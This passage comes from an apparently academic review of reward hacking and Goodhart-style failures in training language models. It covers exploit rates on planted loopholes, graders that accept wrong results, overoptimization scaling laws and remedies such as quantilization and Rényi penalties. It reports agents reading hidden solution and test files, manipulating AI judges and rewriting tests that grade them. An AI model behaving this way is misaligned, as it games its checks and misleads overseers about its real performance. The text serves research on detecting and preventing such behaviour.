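The repairs did not make the honest task noticeably harder, since the success rate was 83.2 per cent before and 82.8 per cent after. On their own, the four repairs lowered the exploit rate by 2.4, 1.3, 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. These add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 available, so more than one repair must have worked against some of the exploits. But no single repair removed half of the exploits, so a designer who found one source and stopped there would have left most of them in place. The experiment cannot rank the three sources, because two of the repairs address more than one.

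Repairing the environment also does not repair the reward. Zheng and colleagues examined which confirmed exploits each of six standard isolation methods would have prevented. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the routes by which agents could reach hidden answers or influence the grading. None of the six methods helped when the grader's criterion failed to capture the task.

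### Loopholes planted on purpose

Researchers usually have to infer the source of a failure from what the system did. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the loophole themselves. They gave an agent playing simple text games, such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, access to a small file system. In some games, they hid a file with the solution or put a bug in the rules. In two-player games, they left the opponent's instructions where the agent could read them, or added a file that let the agent alter what the opponent saw. A program records whether the agent uses the loophole, so nobody has to judge its behaviour afterwards.

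This method uses the 2016 trip wire idea for measurement. However, all four loopholes fall under environment access, so the results don't cover observation limits or badly designed rewards. The method also assumes that the original game has no bugs. A recorded hack may not be deliberate, because an agent may open a file while exploring.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which applies the method to 89 command-line tasks, shows why it is useful to know the source of an error. It put the solutions and tests in a folder and varied the instructions. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 per cent of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9 per cent, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 per cent with the general warning, and fell only to 16.3 per cent when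 the instructions named the forbidden folder.

The figures without a warning probably overstate dishonesty, since the note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them. Still, the paper points out that the general warning is the realistic case, because designers seldom know which loopholes exist. A designer who could name the folder in a warning could also delete it, and deletion would work on Gemini too.

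### One gap, many failure rates

Knowing the source of a gap is not enough to predict how often a system will exploit it. Thaman gave the same tasks, with the same loopholes, to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and initial training. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). V3 probably used an exploit in only one or two runs, but the two intervals are far apart.

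The models differ mainly in their later training, which consisted of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and relied mostly on imitating examples for V3. Thaman calls the result strong evidence of an association but not proof that reinforcement learning was the cause, because the two training procedures also differed in other ways. The cause matters less here than the fact that inspecting the tasks alone could not have predicted the difference in results.

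The same model can also behave differently when the loopholes stay the same. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rise across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance, though the increase for Sonnet alone could be.

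Agents also exploit loopholes with the same source at different rates. Across 12 models, Roth and colleagues found that agents exploited the planted bugs in 34.8 per cent of runs on average, read the hidden solutions in 12.7 per cent and tried to alter what an opponent saw in 3.8 per cent. A model's rate on one loophole poorly predicted its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs and the hidden solutions in 10 per cent, while Grok 4.1 Fast read the instructions in 25.7 per cent and the solutions in 56.3 per cent. Some loopholes were easier to find than others, which may explain part of the variation.

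A designer with many gaps to close and little time cannot use a list of error sources to decide which to close first. To decide, the designer needs trial runs with the model in question, on tasks as hard as those it will face.

### Gaps that nobody has found

Repair by source works only on gaps that somebody has noticed, and the number noticed depends on who looks for them. Rajan had two AI models attack the same 49 bug-fixing tasks. An attack succeeded if the submission passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8 per cent over three runs. Some of these submissions may be valid alternative fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent, but the stronger model still finds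 more than twice as many faulty tasks.

Even a thorough repair can also leave many flaws in place. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of bug-fixing tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found a working hack for 23.

Developers often learn the source of an error only after it has caused a failure. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, bases its blocking rules on hacks already observed. Such rules stop a known hack from recurring, but the hack may have earned a reward before the rule was written.

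One reply is that a complete inventory of sources still works as a checklist before training. If every gap between proxy and goal lies in one of the three components, a designer can examine all three without waiting for a failure. Teams already have the material for such a checklist. In *Avalon-M1*, for example, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) sort the hacks from their own training environments under headings that include leaked reference answers, lookup tables and constant answers. Inspection can also find many exploits in advance. Using only the task files, BenchShield recovered 77 to 100 per cent, depending on the benchmark, of the exploit routes that people had confirmed in actual runs.

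The reply is right about the categories, but even if the three headings cover every possible source, a designer can still miss most of the individual flaws under each. BenchShield's figures also include only exploits that somebody had already identified, and nobody can calculate what share of the unknown ones it would find.

The best evidence for the checklist comes from a test that does not depend on how clever an attacker is. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took the correct results, corrupted them in simple ways, such as scaling them or deleting values, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of those values were missing. AI attackers had not hacked any of the five tasks. Rajan corrected four of the graders. The fifth accepted a map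 whose values were a third too high, and correcting that grader requires a specialist to decide how much error to allow in the method.

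## What does knowing the mechanism help to predict and prevent?

A designer who can't close a known gap between proxy and goal has to decide how hard to optimize the proxy. Knowing the mechanism helps with this decision because the four kinds of failure grow differently as optimization gets stronger. Garrabrant also matched each kind with a remedy.

| Mechanism | Effect of stronger optimization | Garrabrant's remedy |
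|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The goal keeps rising, but by less than forecast | A better-correlated proxy or a discounted estimate |
| Extremal | The goal rises, then levels off or falls | Quantilization or regularization |
| Causal | The proxy rises without the goal | Selecting instead of intervening, or checking what causes what |
| Adversarial | The other agent adapts | Secrecy, which is weak |

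The first row assumes normal noise, since heavy-tailed noise can make the goal fall again.

Some of these remedies conflict, so a wrong diagnosis can do harm. If the error is normal noise, the designer should still take the option with the highest proxy value, but that may be the worst choice if the failure is extremal. Garrabrant's only other idea against adversaries was to pick a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that nobody else can influence the result. Garrabrant did not recommend this, because optimizing that hard would cause extremal failures.

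### The four remedies in practice

When noise is the only problem, the designer can still choose the highest-scoring answer and lower the estimate of its value. In the earlier example, the chosen answer, out of 100, scored 5.6 points above average but was worth only about 4.5. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the reward model is can estimate the value by scoring the chosen answer with a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first's. The second score will average about 4.5 because it wasn't used to choose the answer. Developers do something similar when they keep test data out of training.

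A designer can also look for a proxy that correlates better with the goal, but a correlation measured before training may not hold during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to compare short stories, then trained language models to write stories the judges preferred. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the quick judges reached higher ratings from the reference judge. When the judges and the story-writing models had 4 billion parameters each, ratings peaked at 961 with the quick judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, on a scale like the one used for chess players.

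The reference judge also answered immediately, which may have favoured the quick judges, and Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. A follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Still, the result fits the classification, because a better correlation on familiar stories reduces regressional error but guarantees little about the new stories a model writes to score well with its judge.

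*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from each answer's score before picking the best of N answers. The penalty is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, so it can change which answer is chosen, unlike multiplying every score by 4/5. It therefore works more like a remedy for extremal failure.

Quantilization is a simpler remedy for extremal failure. The designer ranks the options by proxy value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as in a random draw from all the options. Suppose one cleaning routine in 10,000 floods the office and also gets the highest possible reading from the mess sensor. A search through ten million routines for the highest reading will almost certainly return one that floods the office. A random pick from the top 1 per cent will do so only one time in a hundred.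 The drawback is that a random pick will usually miss the best routines even when they are harmless.

Regularization adds a penalty or limit that keeps a system close to familiar behaviour. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model's internal changes shift direction much more in training runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. They therefore restricted updates to a clean reference set of directions. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance. One could expect little more than a delay, because the reward was still faulty.

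For causal failures, Garrabrant suggests selecting among existing cases, or checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. With language models, selecting can mean generating many answers and keeping the best, without training the model on the scores.

A designer who cannot change the reward may still be able to block the path that bypasses the goal. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes experiments in which a program rewrote a model's instructions to raise a faulty reward. Hacking generally increased and the true reward fell. After a second language model deleted the passages that described the hack, the faulty reward fell, but hacking became rarer and the true reward rose.

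This worked because the hack was written in plain English. Ordinary training stores it in the model's weights, where it is much harder to find. *IR³* (2026) suggests splitting a learned reward into a clean part and a part that reflects hacks. The designer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or cap it.

One defense against adversaries is to keep the proxy secret. This may stop an employee from gaming a bonus formula, but Garrabrant did not expect it to work against a superintelligent system. Secrecy is already weak against any system in training, because each reward reveals something about the grader. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts can learn the judge's biases and tailor its answers to them.

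### Measuring how overoptimization grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, tested how the goal changes as optimization continues. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the goal. They used this gold model to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results.

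Gao and colleagues then used each smaller model as a proxy. They optimized a language model against it in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked both scores. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. If the original model gives an answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimized model gives it with probability P(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

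KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. The study's measure of distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence.

The gold score R rose, peaked and fell, and two formulas described it well:

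- R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning
- R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They also interpreted the constants in terms of the Goodhart mechanisms. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. Without the b term, the gold score would also follow a straight line, with slope a, so the difference between the two slopes can be read as regressional error. The b term bends the gold curve downwards. They attributed this bend mostly to extremal failure, because the answers increasingly differ from those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which fits this explanation if larger models handle unfamiliar answers better.

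Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the formula for reinforcement learning. The gold score R peaks where its slope, a − b − b log d, is zero, which happens when log d is 3. The peak is therefore near d = 20, where R is 20 × (1 − 0.75), or about 5. Near d = 55, R is back to zero, its value before training.

### What fresh reward models can do

Developers often counter overoptimization by training in rounds. Before each round, they collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then covers a distance of d/k, and the final score is

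R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

With four rounds in the example, the extra term is 0.25 × 20 × log 4, or about 7, which raises the gold score at d = 20 from 5 to about 12.

The diagnosis also helps predict what this remedy cannot fix. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.25 points per unit of distance, so it predicts 25 points at d = 20. After one round the actual score is 5, a shortfall of 20. Of this, 5 points are regressional, because the actual score would reach only 20 even if it rose steadily by 1 point per unit. The other 15 come from the bend. Four rounds reduce the loss from the bend to 8 points but do not change the regressional loss. A fifth round won't change it either, so a developer who wants to recover those 5 points needs a less noisy reward model.

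The formula must fail when there are too many rounds. With 20 rounds, each round covers a distance of 1 and the bend disappears. With more than 20, the predicted score would be above the straight line. Gao and colleagues expected a limit of this kind but did not know where it was.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried the remedy over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences if each round restarted from the original language model. This held even when they trained each reward model on only the newest comparisons. Only the coverage of the data then differed from the first round, not the amount, which supports the extremal diagnosis.

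Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The formula also implies shrinking gains, because log k grows more slowly as k increases. In the worked example, the second, third and fourth rounds add about 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points.

Another result fits the formula badly. Gao and colleagues assumed that distances add up across rounds, as they would if each round continued from the last round's model. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the model did not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting each round and training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Fresh reward models therefore seem better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it.

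Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed √log M, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models.

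The allowed divergence should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40 per cent. However, these experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the rule may not apply to training.

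The result also means that a designer can't conclude that a failure is extremal just because more data raises the peak. The simplified model of Aouad and colleagues explains how the height of the peak depends on the data without any extremal failure, using only a choice among independent normal values with limited information. But the theory only limits the gain and does not predict a fall, so extremal failure is still a plausible explanation for the downward part of the curve.

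### When a KL penalty fails

Many developers regularize a language model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from its reward. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward has a heavy tail. KL divergence is an average over all the model's answers, so a change that affects very few of them adds very little to the penalty, however extreme their scores are.

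Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Only one ordinary answer in a billion scores above 1,000, and these answers average 1,500. If a model gives such answers 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer that scores above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the average also rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5, nats.

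If these extreme scores are errors, they do not advance the goal, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. The penalty is much safer if the error has a light tail and is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues prove that performance on the goal can then grow without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty, as long as that performance has no upper bound.

A best-of-N experiment without a penalty illustrated the effect of the tail. Each option had a true value and an independent error, and the option with the highest sum was selected, for N from 1 to 65,536. The standard deviation was 2 for the true values and 1 for most of the errors, so the proxy was fairly good before selection. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true value kept rising as N increased. The experiment also combined three heavy-tailed error distributions, a lognormal and two Student's t, with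 two distributions of true value. In five of these six combinations, the winner's true value peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection barely raised the true value at any N.

In a training experiment that included the penalty, Kwa and colleagues used a reward model's score as the goal and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often an answer contained the word "the". They adjusted the penalty during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" a little too often. By the end it was filling its answers with it, and the proxy score exceeded a billion.

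Real reward models may not have such tails. In the open models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the scores of ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed. A search for extreme inputs found only very improbable ones with modest scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the decline in the 2022 curves came from errors that depend on the goal, which is compatible with an extremal failure.

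Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, confirmed that the penalty can fail and tested a replacement. They raised a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking but makes the tails heavier. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed. They then used the Rényi divergence of order α,

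D = log(Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

which puts more weight on answers that have become much more likely. With orders from 2 to 10, the evaluator's score rose and then levelled off.

In the earlier example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the model that gives answers scoring above 1,000 and 18.4 nats for the one that gives answers scoring above a million. It is therefore larger for the model that exploits rarer answers, whereas the KL divergence is smaller. As the order goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence depends only on the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), which quantilization limits to 1/q.

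Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy artificially, and their mathematical guarantee limits how far the proxy can rise but does not ensure any gain in the goal. Still, the experiments support the view that a designer needs to know how heavy the tail is as well as the mechanism. Heavy-tailed noise that is independent of the goal counts as regressional, but the usual advice for regressional failures, to take the top option, is wrong for it. The designer should instead optimize less, as with an extremal failure.

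### What the curves leave out

Somebody has to measure the goal to see a gold curve peak. The language-model experiments used another model's score, which is itself a proxy for human judgement. For example, the reference judge for the short stories agreed with readers' votes on 79 per cent of pairs. Outside the laboratory, a developer could have experts regularly check a small sample of answers. Developers cannot measure a gold curve if nobody can judge the answers reliably, even with plenty of time.

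The curves also can't distinguish every mechanism. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones in their data, but the remedies differ. If a model pads its answers, discounting its score will improve the forecast but won't stop the padding. Garrabrant's test can help the developer tell the two failures apart. It compares the quality of the trained model's answers with that of answers from the original model that happen to score as high. If the original model's answers are clearly better, training has probably raised the score through something other than quality.

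The 2022 study left out adversarial failures because its models were too weak to produce them, but later models have produced them. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers models that manipulate AI judges, conceal errors and rewrite the tests that grade them. A curve fitted to weaker models cannot predict the point at which such behaviour starts.

Distance from the starting point is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. A model that could already exploit a faulty reward before being trained on it would do so at d = 0, where the formula predicts no overoptimization.

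### A case that needs both labels

The 2022 experiments also assumed that the labels were correct. But raters may prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite the grasping hand as an example. In such cases, knowing only the mechanism can lead to the wrong remedy.

Suppose a company trains a language model to summarize long contracts. Raters see the summaries but have no time to read the contracts, and a reward model learns from their ratings. Lawyers who check a small sample in full find that accuracy improves at first, then falls as the summaries fill up with precise details that aren't in the contracts. The failure is extremal because precise details were usually a sign of accuracy in the early summaries but no longer are in the more detailed summaries that training now produces.

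A team that knows only the mechanism would collect fresh ratings of the current summaries and train a new reward model. That would work if the source were reward design, because the raters would mark down invented details and the new reward model would learn from their ratings. But these raters can't tell which details are invented, so their new ratings would repeat the mistake. With the numbers from the worked example, four rounds would still add 7 points of approval from raters who can't check the details.

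A team that knows only the source, an observation limit, would show the raters the relevant clauses next to each summary. If it then had them rate the old summaries again, it would learn little, because most of their precise details were correct. The new reward model would still favour precise details because its training data would contain few invented ones. The right fix is to show the raters the clauses and have them judge the current summaries.

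The company can test its diagnosis of the source by asking the raters to judge fifty current summaries, first without the clauses and then with them. If the raters mark down the invented details even without seeing the clauses, the source is reward design, and ordinary ratings of the current summaries are enough.
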